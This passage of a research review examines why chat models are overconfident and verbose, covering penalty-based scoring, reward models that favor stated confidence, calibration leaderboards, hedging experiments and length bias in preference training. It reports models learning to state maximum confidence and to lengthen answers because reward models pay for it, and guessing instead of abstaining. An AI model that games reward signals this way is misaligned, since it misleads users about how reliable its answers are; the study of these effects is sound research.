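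A penalty for wrong answers changes the best strategy. Kalai and colleagues propose setting a confidence threshold *t* and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for an error, with one point for a right answer and zero for "I don't know". A model whose answer has a probability *c* of being right then has an expected score of:

$$c - (1-c)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

This is positive only if *c* is greater than *t*. At a threshold of 0.75, the paper lists the penalty as 2 points, but its formula gives 3. The table compares the expected score for answering under different penalties. A negative number means "I don't know" would score better.

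| Chance of being right | No penalty | Penalty 1 (*t* = 0.5) | Penalty 3 (*t* = 0.75) | Penalty 9 (*t* = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.30 | −0.40 | −1.80 | −6.00 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

Some school exams, including older versions of the American SAT, have used such penalties. Kalai and colleagues want benchmarks to state the threshold in the instructions so a model can adjust to it.

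The proof concerns the best way to take a test, but a test score isn't itself a training signal. Kalai and colleagues argue that scores shape training because developers compete on them, but they didn't test this by training models under different scoring rules. The link is more direct in reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. For example, Tülu 3's reward followed the same scoring rule, so the grades were the training signal.

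A reward of this kind also favors giving the same guess every time. Suppose again that A is right on 60% of a group of questions and B on the other 40%, and that the model can't tell which questions are which. If it answers A in 60% of its attempts and B in the rest, it is right 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). If it always answers A, it is right 60% of the time. Always answering A therefore earns more reward, but it raises the model's sampling confidence to 100%, which is 40 points too high. This could make a model overconfident even when the reward is completely accurate.

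Right-or-wrong grading explains guessing better than it explains a confident tone. Software that checks only the final answer gives the same score to "B, although I'm not sure" and "Definitely B". The three birthdays that DeepSeek-V3 gave also differed, so its sampling confidence was low, but someone who asked once would have received a single date and no sign of doubt.

The same grading gives no credit for a clarifying question. Kalai and colleagues mention this but leave ambiguous prompts out of their theory, because their definition of an error depends only on the prompt and the response. Under that definition, an answer about cellphones can't be classified as an error when the user asked about "phones" but meant landlines.

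### Do raters prefer certainty?

Raters may prefer answers that sound certain, and preference training would then teach the model to sound that way. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) examined RLHF datasets and found a bias against uncertain language. It argues that this bias makes models less likely to express uncertainty, and that replacing RLHF with DPO would not solve the problem because both learn from the same preferences.

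Some preference for certainty is reasonable. When two answers are both correct, the one without hedging is more useful. The preference does harm when raters can't tell that a confident answer is wrong, or when they choose a confident answer over one with justified hedging.

### Reward models and confidence scores

In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested whether reward models also favor certainty. They used RewardBench, a collection of prompts, each with a better and a worse answer. They added an instruction to give a confidence score from 0 to 10, then attached a random score to each answer, either high (7 to 10) or low (0 to 3). For example, an answer about how to detail a car might end with "Confidence: 2".

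Without confidence scores, the reward models were good at picking the better answer. They picked the worse answer much more often when it had a high score and the better answer had a low one. The clearest test compared two copies of the same answer that differed only in the confidence score. The reward models consistently rated the high-confidence copy higher, whether the answer was the better or the worse of the original pair.

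Every reward model that Leng and colleagues tested favored high confidence for bad answers as well as good ones, although the strength of this preference varied. A reward model that can judge quality should favor low confidence when the answer is bad. The preference for high confidence was weaker when they removed the instruction that asked for a confidence score, so part of the effect may depend on how they framed the test.

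The experiment does not show where the preference comes from. Leng and colleagues note that the data used to train reward models rarely contains numerical confidence scores. The reward models may have learned a general preference for confident language from raters and applied it to confidence scores, but the researchers did not test this.

### What happens when a reward model scores confidence

Leng and colleagues then trained models to test whether this preference affects stated confidence. They started from SFT versions of Llama3-8B and Mistral-7B and trained them further with PPO. One setup used ordinary prompts and an ordinary reward model. A second used the same reward model but asked for a confidence score in a quarter of the single-turn prompts, so the reward model rated those answers with their confidence scores attached.

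They also developed two corrections. One of them, PPO-M, changes the reward model. They took pairs of better and worse answers, attached both a high and a low confidence score to each answer, and trained the reward model to favor high confidence on the better answer and low confidence on the worse one. This requires no information about which answers are correct.

PPO-C leaves the reward model alone and adjusts its ratings. It removes the confidence score from the answer, gets a reward *r* for the text that remains, and compares it with a running average *r̄* of recent rewards. With the stated confidence *s* on a scale from 0 to 1, the adjusted reward is:

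$$r_{\text{new}} = r + 2\,(r - \bar{r})\,(s - 0.5)$$

Suppose an answer's reward is 1 point above average. Stating 90% confidence adds 0.8 points, and stating 10% subtracts 0.8. For an answer 1 point below average, the signs reverse, so the model earns more reward by stating low confidence.

The table shows the expected calibration error of Llama3-8B's stated confidence when it answered without written reasoning. "Requests" means some training prompts included a request for a confidence score.

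| Test | SFT only | Ordinary PPO | PPO with requests | PPO-M | PPO-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade-school mathematics) | 0.861 | 0.884 | 0.895 | 0.839 | 0.803 |
| SciQ (science exams) | 0.093 | 0.068 | 0.096 | 0.027 | 0.032 |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 0.208 | 0.173 | 0.222 | 0.121 | 0.046 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.461 | 0.425 | 0.548 | 0.399 | 0.349 |
| Object counting | 0.505 | 0.508 | 0.497 | 0.479 | 0.441 |
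| Professional knowledge (from MMLU) | 0.431 | 0.408 | 0.495 | 0.385 | 0.332 |

The most informative comparison is between PPO with requests and PPO-M, because they used the same training prompts but different reward models. PPO-M, which used the corrected reward model, had lower error on all six tests. This is good evidence that a reward model's preference for high scores can cause overconfidence.

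If a model is overconfident at every confidence level, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus its calibration error. By this rough estimate, the model trained with requests had an average stated confidence of about 99% to 100% on every test, including GSM8K, where it got only about 10% of the answers right. Its confidence scores were also almost useless for telling right answers from wrong ones, so it had apparently learned to report the maximum nearly every time.

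Ordinary PPO had a much smaller effect. Leng and colleagues write that it made calibration worse than SFT alone, but for Llama3-8B the calibration error fell on four of the six tests in the table, and accuracy on those four rose by 2.5 to 5.4 percentage points. By the same rough calculation, average confidence rose on all six tests, but by less than 2 points. For Mistral-7B, the calibration error rose on five of the six tests, by at most 0.017.

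Most of Llama3-8B's overconfidence was therefore present before PPO. After SFT alone, its average stated confidence was already about 87% to 99% on these tests, even where it got most of the answers wrong. The reward model's preference can't explain that. The SFT examples may be responsible, given the mismatch OpenAI saw between what trainers know and what the model knows. Leng and colleagues did not test the base model, so their results can't confirm this or rule it out.

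The corrections lowered calibration error on all six tests compared with ordinary PPO, but they did not make the confidence scores very informative. If one right answer and one wrong answer are picked at random, a useless score would be higher for the right one 50% of the time. On CommonsenseQA, the right answer had the higher score 58% of the time with ordinary PPO, 56% with PPO-M and 58% with PPO-C, although PPO-C cut the calibration error from 0.173 to 0.046. Most of the improvement on that test came from lower stated confidence overall, rather than from better separation of right and wrong answers.

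This may be because neither correction checks whether an answer is true. PPO-C raises the reward for confident answers that the reward model already scores highly, and PPO-M relies on which answer in a pair was judged better. Both work only as well as these judgments match correctness. A fluent wrong answer that the reward model rates above average would still get a higher reward if it came with a high confidence score.

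Leng and colleagues also adapted PPO-M to DPO. When Mistral-7B answered directly, this version had a lower calibration error than ordinary DPO on five of the six tests, including TruthfulQA, where the error fell from 0.291 to 0.104. It also separated right answers from wrong ones better on some tests. On GSM8K with written reasoning, a right answer had a higher confidence score than a wrong one in 72% of comparisons, up from 53%. But the researchers gave this model extra training on new data, and ordinary DPO on the same data also produced some of the improvement in calibration.

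These experiments used models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and reward models from 2024 or earlier. Developers have since changed how they train both, so the preference may be stronger or weaker in current reward models.

### An answer in the model's own turn

Chat training also teaches a model to tell its own messages from the user's, using markers that separate the speakers. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense report that, in an experiment published in 2026 by Sanz-Guerrero and other colleagues, instruction-tuned models were significantly more confident in an answer when it appeared as their own output than when the user supplied it.

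Moving an answer from one speaker to the other doesn't change whether it is correct, so if average confidence differs between the two placements, at most one can match the model's accuracy. The difference alone doesn't show whether the model is overconfident about its own answers, underconfident about the user's, or both. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense treat this difference as part of the reason that post-training harms calibration.

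The finding is also surprising given sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, which they mention as another effect of RLHF. A model that adjusts its confidence to match the user's beliefs should be more confident in an answer the user supplies. The user in the experiment may not have seemed committed to the answer, or the model's own turn may have had a stronger effect.

Any preference of this kind would affect the usual way of measuring stated confidence. Researchers, like ordinary users, often ask a model for its confidence immediately after it answers, when the answer is in the model's own turn. The model could then report higher confidence than it would if the same answer appeared in a user's message.

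Sharpening probabilities through a reward changes the model lastingly, whereas the effect of the speaker in the chat format depends on how someone arranges the conversation. If the speaker's effect is large, part of the measured confidence gap between base and tuned models could come from the format researchers use to question them. Comparing the same tuned model's confidence in both placements at each stage of post-training would show whether the difference comes from SFT, where a model usually first learns the chat format, or whether preference training adds to it.

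## How do current models word their certainty, and do readers believe them?

On very hard questions, current models' stated confidence is still far above their accuracy. Some models have become much better at declining to answer when they don't know, but the model that gets the most facts right is not the one that declines most reliably. Most of this evidence comes from outside testers, because developers publish little about calibration.

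### What developers report

In a September 2026 review, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration results in the public technical reports and model cards for nine model families: GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2, Llama 3, Qwen3, Gemma 3, GPT-OSS and OLMo 3. All nine had results from dozens of capability and safety tests. OpenAI had included calibration in its 2023 GPT-4 report, but later releases did not include it.

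The researchers call their review an illustration rather than a complete survey, and say they may have missed isolated cases. The review also can't show what the companies measure privately. But the researchers argue that difficulty doesn't justify leaving calibration out. The standard measures need only a confidence figure and a right-or-wrong mark for each answer, and most of the benchmarks in these reports can supply both. Calibration is harder to measure for essays, summaries and other open-ended answers, because there is no agreed way to define confidence or correctness for them.

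### Confidence on Humanity's Last Exam

One prominent test, *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), does publish calibration errors. It now has 2,500 public expert-level questions in mathematics, the sciences and the humanities. One asks how many paired tendons a small bone in a hummingbird's tail supports. For each question, the model has to give an explanation, a short answer and a confidence score from 0% to 100%.

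The leaderboard on Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* page ranks models by accuracy and also gives a root-mean-square (RMS) calibration error. This resembles the expected calibration error (ECE), but squares the gap between confidence and accuracy in each bin before averaging, then takes the square root:

$$\text{RMS error} = \sqrt{\sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl(\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr)^2}$$

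Large gaps count for more in the RMS error than in the ECE. If half the answers have a gap of 0.20 and the other half have none, the ECE is 0.10 and the RMS error is 0.14.

When *Humanity's Last Exam* first came out, models typically got less than 10% of the questions right and had calibration errors above 80%. By 7 August 2025, the most accurate model on Scale AI's leaderboard for the exam got 25% right, with a calibration error of 50%. In late November 2026, the leader got 55% right, with a calibration error of 39%. The lowest calibration error on the leaderboard was 20%, for a model that got 46.5% right. For some newer entries, including Claude Sonnet 5.5, the leaderboard lists accuracy but not calibration error.

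Rising accuracy explains much of this improvement. The table again uses accuracy plus calibration error as a rough estimate of average confidence. The data are Scale's results of 1 May 2026, as listed in the encyclopedia entry *Humanity's Last Exam*.

| Model | Accuracy (%) | Calibration error (%) | Estimated average confidence (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview (Google) | 46.4 | 51 | 97 |
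| GPT-5.4 Pro (OpenAI) | 44.3 | 38 | 82 |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 40.6 | 50 | 91 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (Anthropic) | 36.2 | 47 | 83 |
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot AI) | 24.4 | 67 | 91 |
| GLM 4.5 (Z.ai) | 8.3 | 79 | 87 |
| Mistral Medium 3 (Mistral AI) | 4.5 | 77 | 82 |
| Nova Pro (Amazon) | 4.4 | 80 | 84 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was right about ten times as often as Nova Pro, but both had an estimated average confidence above 80%. The estimate is probably too high for some of the more accurate models, whose gaps between confidence and accuracy may vary more from one group of answers to another. Even so, these figures would be hard to explain without substantial overconfidence.

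The exam probably makes models look more overconfident than they are on ordinary questions, because a question with a short written answer reached human reviewers only if several leading models had got it wrong. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model answers 100 questions with 70% confidence and gets 30 wrong. If an exam keeps only those 30, the model's accuracy on them is zero, and it appears overconfident by 70 percentage points. This bias is strongest for the models the organizers used to filter questions, and it should be weaker for later ones.

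Errors in the answer key can have a similar effect, since a confident correct answer is then marked wrong. According to another version of the encyclopedia entry *Humanity's Last Exam*, the research organization FutureHouse suggested in July 2025 that about 30% of the answers to the exam's text-only chemistry and biology questions could be wrong. The exam's team partially replicated that result and has since launched a regularly updated version.

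### Do reasoning models state their confidence better?

Writing out their reasoning before answering could help reasoning models detect when they are uncertain. OpenAI's o3 seemed to be an example in April 2025, when its error on the exam was far lower than earlier models'. Han, Lee and colleagues (2025) at Scale AI, which helped create the exam, examined this result in *How Calibrated Are OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini?*

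They compared each model's own confidence scores with scores drawn at random from 0% to 100%.

| Model | Accuracy (%) | Average confidence (%) | Calibration error (%) | Error with random confidence (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 20.3 | 55 | 34 | 36 |
| o4-mini | 18.1 | 77 | 57 | 39 |
| o3-mini | 13.4 | 96 | 80 | 42 |
| o1 | 8.0 | 93 | 83 | 45 |

Random confidence scores had lower errors than the models' own scores for every model except o3, whose small advantage was not statistically significant. The scores o3 gave were spread almost evenly over the whole range, and its accuracy did not clearly rise with its confidence. Its error was low mainly because it stated lower confidence on an exam where most of its answers were wrong.

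Han and colleagues then gave the models GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, on which all four were right about 96% to 97% of the time. o3 reported an average confidence of only 84% and had a calibration error of 24%. o1 and o3-mini had errors of 4%, but they said they were 100% confident almost every time, so their low error is weak evidence that they can recognize mistakes.

When Han and colleagues asked o3 to explain its confidence score, its calibration error on GSM8K fell from 24% to 9%, and scores below 50% disappeared. The model didn't provide the explanations, and its accuracy hardly changed. A confidence score that changes this much with the prompt is a poor guide to what the model knows. Still, all four models had lower average confidence on the exam than on GSM8K, so their scores did respond somewhat to difficulty.

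Other research favors reasoning models. In *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, Yoon and colleagues (2025) compared six reasoning models with non-reasoning counterparts on six datasets and found the reasoning models better calibrated in 33 of 36 comparisons. Their calibration improved as the written reasoning progressed, and it got worse when the researchers removed passages where the models explored alternatives or revisited earlier steps. This suggests that the improvement comes from reconsidering the answer, not just from writing more.

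Mei and colleagues (2025) found in *Reasoning about Uncertainty* that the reasoning models they tested were typically overconfident, often stating confidence above 85% even when they were wrong. Deeper reasoning made the overconfidence worse. Asking the models to examine their own reasoning afterward improved calibration for some but not all of them.

These results can partly be reconciled. Yoon and colleagues asked whether reasoning models do better than similar models without long reasoning, and a model can do better than its counterpart while still being badly overconfident. The effect of more reasoning is still disputed, since one team found that calibration improved as reasoning continued and the other found that it got worse. Differences in the questions may explain some of this disagreement, because a model that works at length on a problem beyond its ability can produce a detailed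 argument for a wrong answer.

### Wrong answers and "I don't know"

A confidence score is useful only if someone asks for it. Ordinary users can more easily notice when a model declines to answer, so some tests count those cases separately from wrong answers.

In September 2025, an OpenAI post about the work of Kalai and colleagues compared two models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The results came from the GPT-5 system card, a document describing the model's tests and risks. The older o4-mini was right slightly more often, on 24% of the questions compared with 22% for GPT-5-thinking-mini. But o4-mini gave wrong answers to 75% of the questions and abstained on 1%, while GPT-5-thinking-mini was wrong on 26% and abstained on 52%.

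*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) extends this kind of scoring to business, law, health, software engineering and other fields. An automated system wrote the questions from reliable texts, and people then reviewed them. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, which is Kalai and colleagues' scoring rule with a threshold of 0.5.

When the test came out in November 2025, Claude 4.1 Opus ranked first, ahead of GPT-5.1 and Grok 4. Artificial Analysis (2025), the company behind the test, reported that even the best models scored only slightly above zero, which means they gave almost as many wrong answers as right ones. By early September 2026, Artificial Analysis reported scores of 44 for GPT-6 Astra, the leader, and 43 for Claude Fable 5.1. A net score can rise because a model answers more questions correctly or because it guesses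 less, so higher scores alone don't show that models have become better at identifying questions they can't answer correctly.

A revised version with 3,000 questions followed in October 2026. The company removed questions that had become too easy, so most models score lower than before. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* page at the start of November, Gemini 4 Carbon led with a net score of 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Models scored almost the same on public and private questions, so memorizing the published questions probably had little effect on the ranking.

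Artificial Analysis also reports a "hallucination rate", the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not correct:

$$\text{Hallucination rate} = \frac{\text{wrong}}{\text{wrong} + \text{partly right} + \text{not attempted}}$$

Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy of any model, at 68%. Its net score of 46 implies that it answered about 22% of the questions wrongly and declined or only partly answered about 10%, so its hallucination rate was close to 70%. Carbon's hallucination rate was 11%. Together with its net score, this implies that it answered about 59% of the questions correctly and about 5% wrongly, and gave no full answer to the remaining 37%.

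Which model is better depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. With no penalty, Fable 5.1 wins by 68 points to 59. With a one-point penalty, Carbon wins by 54 to 46, and with a three-point penalty, it wins by about 45 to 2. Fable 5.1 might abstain more if its instructions stated such a penalty, so this comparison applies only to how the two models answered this test.

A low hallucination rate doesn't by itself show good judgment, since a model that replied "I don't know" to everything would have a rate of 0%. In September 2026, MiniCPM5-1B, a model with only about a billion parameters, had the lowest rate, 1%. On the questions it didn't get right, it almost never gave a wrong answer.

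In *Is Length Really A Liability?*, Neergaard, Qiu and Chersoni (2026) found another case of a model that abstained often but still answered unreliably. They gave three small open models 999 yes-or-no questions from BoolQ and also allowed "I don't know" as an answer. DeepSeek-LLM-7B abstained on 42% of the questions, but its yes-or-no answers were right only about a quarter of the time, which is worse than random guessing.

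The table combines these results. The figures for Carbon and Fable 5.1 are estimates from their published scores, and the "no answer" column includes partly right answers. The last column is the share of right answers among those that were fully right or wrong. The three tests differ too much in difficulty to compare results across them.

| Test and model | Right (%) | Wrong (%) | No answer (%) | Right when answering (%) |
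|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA, o4-mini | 24 | 75 | 1 | 24 |
| SimpleQA, GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22 | 26 | 52 | 46 |
| AA-Omniscience v1.1, Claude Fable 5.1 | 68 | 22 | 10 | 76 |
| AA-Omniscience v1.1, Gemini 4 Carbon | 59 | 5 | 37 | 93 |
| BoolQ, Phi-4-mini | 61 | 38 | 1 | 62 |
| BoolQ, Qwen2.5-7B | 72 | 19 | 10 | 79 |
| BoolQ, DeepSeek-LLM-7B | 14 | 44 | 42 | 24 |

Neergaard and colleagues also placed the BoolQ questions at the end of conversations of up to 21 turns. In one version, the earlier turns were written to push the model toward the wrong answer. As these conversations got longer, Qwen2.5-7B became less accurate and abstained less, while Phi-4-mini abstained more. How often a model abstains on isolated questions may therefore be a poor guide to how it behaves late in a long chat.

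Some published rankings now give credit for abstaining. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives AA-Omniscience 15% of the company's overall index, with 10% for accuracy and 5% for avoiding hallucinations. This partly addresses Kalai and colleagues' complaint that common benchmarks reward guessing, although accuracy still counts twice as much as avoiding hallucinations.

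### Certainty in ordinary prose

Few users ask for a percentage, and most answers include neither a confidence score nor a refusal, so readers have to judge certainty from the wording. A plain assertion such as "The treaty was signed in 1648" sounds certain, while "I think it was 1648" and "It was probably 1648" are hedged. A general disclaimer such as "I can make mistakes, so please check important information" doesn't help readers tell whether this particular date is wrong.

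Hedges help readers only when they appear more often on wrong answers than on right ones. Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 80 right. If it hedges 25 of its answers, including 15 of the 20 wrong ones, then 93% of the plain answers are right but only 40% of the hedged ones, so a reader would know to check the hedged answers. If it hedges all 100, every answer looks equally doubtful, although 80 are right.

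Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense count hedging on every response as a calibration failure, just like constant certainty. Saying "about 80% likely" every time would at least match the accuracy in this example. Many readers would probably take a vaguer phrase, such as "this may be wrong", to mean the answer is less likely than that to be right, so the model would seem underconfident.

How much a model hedges can also depend more on how the user asks than on the model's knowledge. *Demands Are All You Need* (2026), a high-school student's first paper, tested GPT-4o-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 100 questions. Half had factual answers, such as who wrote *Hamlet*, and half were matters of opinion, such as whether remote work is better than office work. Each question came in three forms: on its own, with an invitation to add caveats, and with a demand for a straight answer and "no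 maybes".

GPT-4o-mini rated the 900 responses from 0 (no hedging) to 4 (excessive hedging). The table gives the average ratings.

| Type of question | Caveats invited | Question alone | Straight answer demanded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | 0.81 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| Opinion | 2.38 | 1.59 | 0.43 |

When instructed to leave out qualifiers, all three models dropped most of their hedging, even on disputed questions. In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 answered that eating meat is not ethical, then added that this answer was misleading without the qualifiers.

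These findings are modest, partly because the prompts told the models fairly directly how much to hedge, so part of the result is that the models followed instructions. Each model answered each prompt only once, and a human rater who checked 100 responses agreed exactly with the automatic rating on 67. The factual questions the paper gives as examples were also easy, so there was little reason to hedge the answers. The experiment measured style, not correctness, so it can't show whether the demand removed useful warnings or empty ones. Even so, when a user asks for a straight answer, a confident reply is not good evidence that the model is sure.

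### How readers respond

Readers often have only an answer's wording to judge it by. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense give the examples of invented court decisions and wrong drug dosages, which a non-expert can't easily detect.

Steyvers and colleagues (2025), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured how far readers' confidence in an answer differs from the model's. In their experiments, 301 people in the United States read answers and explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o and estimated the chance that each answer was right. The researchers compared these estimates with the probability the model had assigned to its answer.

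People who read the models' default explanations overestimated how often the answers were right. The models' own probabilities also distinguished right answers from wrong ones better than people did, so the explanations left out useful information about the models' uncertainty. Both gaps narrowed when the wording of the explanations matched the models' internal confidence.

Longer explanations made people more confident even when the extra length did not improve accuracy. Readers seem to treat a detailed explanation as a sign that the answer is reliable, so verbosity can add to overconfidence even without confident phrasing.

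Participants judged questions the researchers had selected from existing tests, and had little at stake. People asking about their own work may know more about the subject or check more carefully. The experiments also can't show whether regular users learn to discount long explanations after finding mistakes in them. The models are now old, so the size of the gap may have changed, though the effect of length also depends on the reader.

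In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) tested whether hedging makes people more careful. They asked 404 participants medical questions, with or without showing them answers from a fictional search engine based on a language model. Some answers were plain, some had a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but...", and some had an impersonal one such as "It's not clear, but...".

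First-person hedges made participants less confident in the system and less likely to agree with it, and their own answers became more accurate. An exploratory analysis suggests they accepted fewer of the system's wrong answers, though they still accepted some. The impersonal hedges had similar but weaker effects, which were not statistically significant. This difference in significance is not strong evidence that the word "I" matters, because two effects of similar size can fall on either side of the significance threshold.

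The researchers wrote the hedges into the answers of an invented system, so the experiment shows how people react to hedges but not whether a real model would hedge at the right moments. If a model hedged right and wrong answers equally often, the same hedges could lead people to reject good advice. A single session also can't show whether people would still pay attention to "I'm not sure" after months of reading it in every answer.

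## Why are the answers longer than they need to be?

When a few words would do, most chat models write many more. The best-supported cause is preference training. Longer answers win slightly more often in the comparisons developers collect, and reward models can amplify this into a strong preference for length. Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks can also make models write more, but much of the extra text is reasoning before the answer. In some settings, models also use more words when they are less sure.

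### Measuring unnecessary length

Borisov, Gröger and colleagues (2026), in *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?*, measured verbosity with YapBench, a set of 304 English prompts for which a very short reply is enough. For each prompt, they wrote the shortest reply that is still correct and clear. They then counted how many more characters a model used:

$$\text{excess}_i = \max(0,\; L_i - B_i)$$

*L<sub>i</sub>* is the length of the model's reply to prompt *i*, and *B<sub>i</sub>* is the length of the short reference reply. If the prompt asks for the freezing point of water in Celsius, the reference is "0". A reply of "0 °C" has four characters, including the space, so its excess is 3. A reply that adds the Fahrenheit figure and a note about impurities has an excess of 146.

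The set has 126 factual questions and 118 requests for a single line of code. The other 60 prompts, such as "help", "fix this", "42" or a row of dots, contain little or no information. For these, the reference answer is a short clarifying question ("What do you need help with?") or an acknowledgment ("You're welcome."). The researchers scored only length, so a short guess at what the user meant would score better than a long clarifying question.

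They tested 76 models, counting some twice because they ran them with and without a reasoning mode. The table shows the median excess in characters for eight of them. The overall score is the average of the three medians.

| Model | Unclear prompts | Factual questions | One line of code | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 18 | 36 | 14 | 23 |
| GPT-5.2 | 190 | 49.5 | 21 | 87 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 217.5 | 50.5 | 23 | 97 |
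| GPT-5 | 272.5 | 8.5 | 21 | 101 |
| GPT-4o | 57.5 | 48.5 | 395.5 | 167 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 334.5 | 86.5 | 257 | 226 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 234.5 | 303 | 741 | 426 |
| GLM-4.5 | 1,199.5 | 985.5 | 2,096 | 1,427 |

GLM-4.5 had the highest overall score, about 60 times that of GPT-3.5 Turbo, which had the lowest. Small differences mean little. "The capital of Australia is Canberra." is 29 characters longer than "Canberra", so a median excess of 36 characters on factual questions may just mean that a model answers in full sentences. But GLM-4.5's median excess on the same questions is well over 100 words.

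Some models were brief on clear questions but not on unclear prompts. GPT-5 added the least unnecessary text of any model on factual questions, but wrote about 270 extra characters when the prompt contained almost no information. In one example, a user typed only "1". DeepSeek V3.2's written reasoning described this as ambiguous and included the option of asking for clarification, but the model chose to give facts about the number 1.

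GPT-3.5 Turbo dates from 2023 and belongs to the same series as the original ChatGPT. Despite its first place, the evidence that models have become wordier since then is weak. Among 57 models with known release dates, the correlation between date and overall score was 0.21, which explains about 4% of the variation and could easily be due to chance.

Borisov and colleagues did not check whether the replies were correct. They also tested the models without a system prompt, which is the set of background instructions that chat products usually add. Users of those products may therefore see longer or shorter replies. The published ranking includes no models released in 2026.

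### How a slight preference becomes a strong one

OpenAI blamed ChatGPT's long answers partly on trainers who preferred them. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) examined this explanation using three sets of preference data, and in all three the longer answer was marked as better slightly more often. In WebGPT, people chose between long answers to open questions. Stack used votes on technical questions from Stack Exchange, and RLCD contained conversations in which a language model was prompted to write better and worse replies.

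A slight preference can have a large effect after training. Suppose raters choose the longer of two equally good answers 55% of the time. In the standard formula for reward models, this corresponds to a reward about 0.2 points higher for the longer answer. If the chat model is equally likely to write either answer before RLHF, the ideal result of training is:

$$\pi(\text{long}) = \frac{e^{0.2/\beta}}{1 + e^{0.2/\beta}}$$

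With β = 0.04, the penalty strength Singhal and colleagues normally used, the chance of the long answer rises from 50% to 99%. With β = 0.12, the stronger penalty they also tried, it rises to 84%. Real training doesn't reach this ideal, but the example shows that raters don't need a strong preference for length to produce a model that nearly always gives the longer answer.

Singhal and colleagues then trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models with PPO and measured how much of the increase in reward came from length. They grouped the answers by length into 20-token bands and compared the rewards before and after training within each band. If training had mainly improved the answers, rewards would have risen within the bands. On WebGPT, the average reward rose by 0.82 overall but by only 0.02 within the bands.

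| Data | Average length before and after PPO (tokens) | Correlation of reward with length | Share of reward gain not due to length |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 → 230 | 0.72 | 2% |
| Stack | 203 → 257 | 0.55 | 53% |
| RLCD | 59 → 94 | 0.67 | 27% |

The 2% for WebGPT is uncertain because few answers from before and after training had similar lengths. With the stronger penalty, which kept the lengths closer together, the share was 15%. Either way, length accounted for most of the gain on WebGPT and RLCD, and nearly half on Stack. The Stack answers were already close to the maximum length before PPO, so they had less room to grow.

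To see how far length alone could go, the researchers replaced the reward model with a formula that measured only how close an answer was to a target length *T*:

$$R(y) = 1 - \left|\frac{\text{length}(y)}{T} - 1\right|$$

Language models judged the resulting answers against those of the SFT model. On WebGPT, the model trained for length won 56% of these comparisons, and ordinary PPO won 58%. The figures were 59% and 58% on Stack, and 64% and 63% on RLCD. A reward based only on length therefore did about as well as one learned from preferences.

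The judges may have preferred longer answers, but this can't fully explain the result. Singhal and colleagues also sampled eight answers from the SFT model and kept the longest. On WebGPT, these averaged 141 tokens and won 48% of comparisons, while the answers from the model trained for length averaged 118 tokens and won 56%. They suspect that the penalty for moving away from the starting model discouraged repetition, so the model reached the target length by adding description. Some of the length that preference training adds may therefore be useful.

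Another experiment suggests that the reward model is the source of the problem. The researchers rebalanced the WebGPT data to remove the advantage of longer answers. The correlation between reward and length fell from 0.72 to −0.13, but the reward model's accuracy at predicting which answer people preferred also fell, from 61.5% to 52.6%, where guessing would give 50%. Apparently, much of what the model had learned was that people tend to prefer longer answers. On RLCD, rebalancing only reduced the correlation from 0.67 to 0.62.

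These were small models with reward models from 2023. More recently, Kim, Oh and Lee wrote in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens* that reward models still often favor longer answers because they score verbosity as quality.

### Do judge models like length more than people do?

Developers can replace human raters with a language model, which is much cheaper. In *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models*, Saito, Wataoka and colleagues (2023) tested whether such a rater favors longer answers. GPT-4 compared answers to three creative prompts, including one for a travel blog post about Hawaii. It tended to choose the longer answer, and almost always did when the difference in length was large. The longer answers may have been better, so this result alone doesn't establish a bias.

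Saito and colleagues then had GPT-4 judge conversations that people had already compared. Its choice usually matched theirs when they had chosen the longer option, but much less often when they had chosen the shorter one. Saito and colleagues turned the difference between these agreement rates into a bias score, where zero means no difference. GPT-4 scored 0.328 and the older GPT-3.5 scored 0.428. The researchers concluded that GPT-4 favors longer answers more than people do.

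The score probably overstates this difference, because the people in the data also tended to prefer longer answers. If people choose the longer answer 60% of the time, and a judge does the same but otherwise chooses at random, the judge will agree with people on 60% of the pairs where they chose the longer answer and on 40% of the rest. The difference between these rates is 0.2, even though the judge chooses longer answers exactly as often as people do. Some of GPT-4's score may come from the same combination of a shared preference for length and ordinary disagreement about which answer is better.

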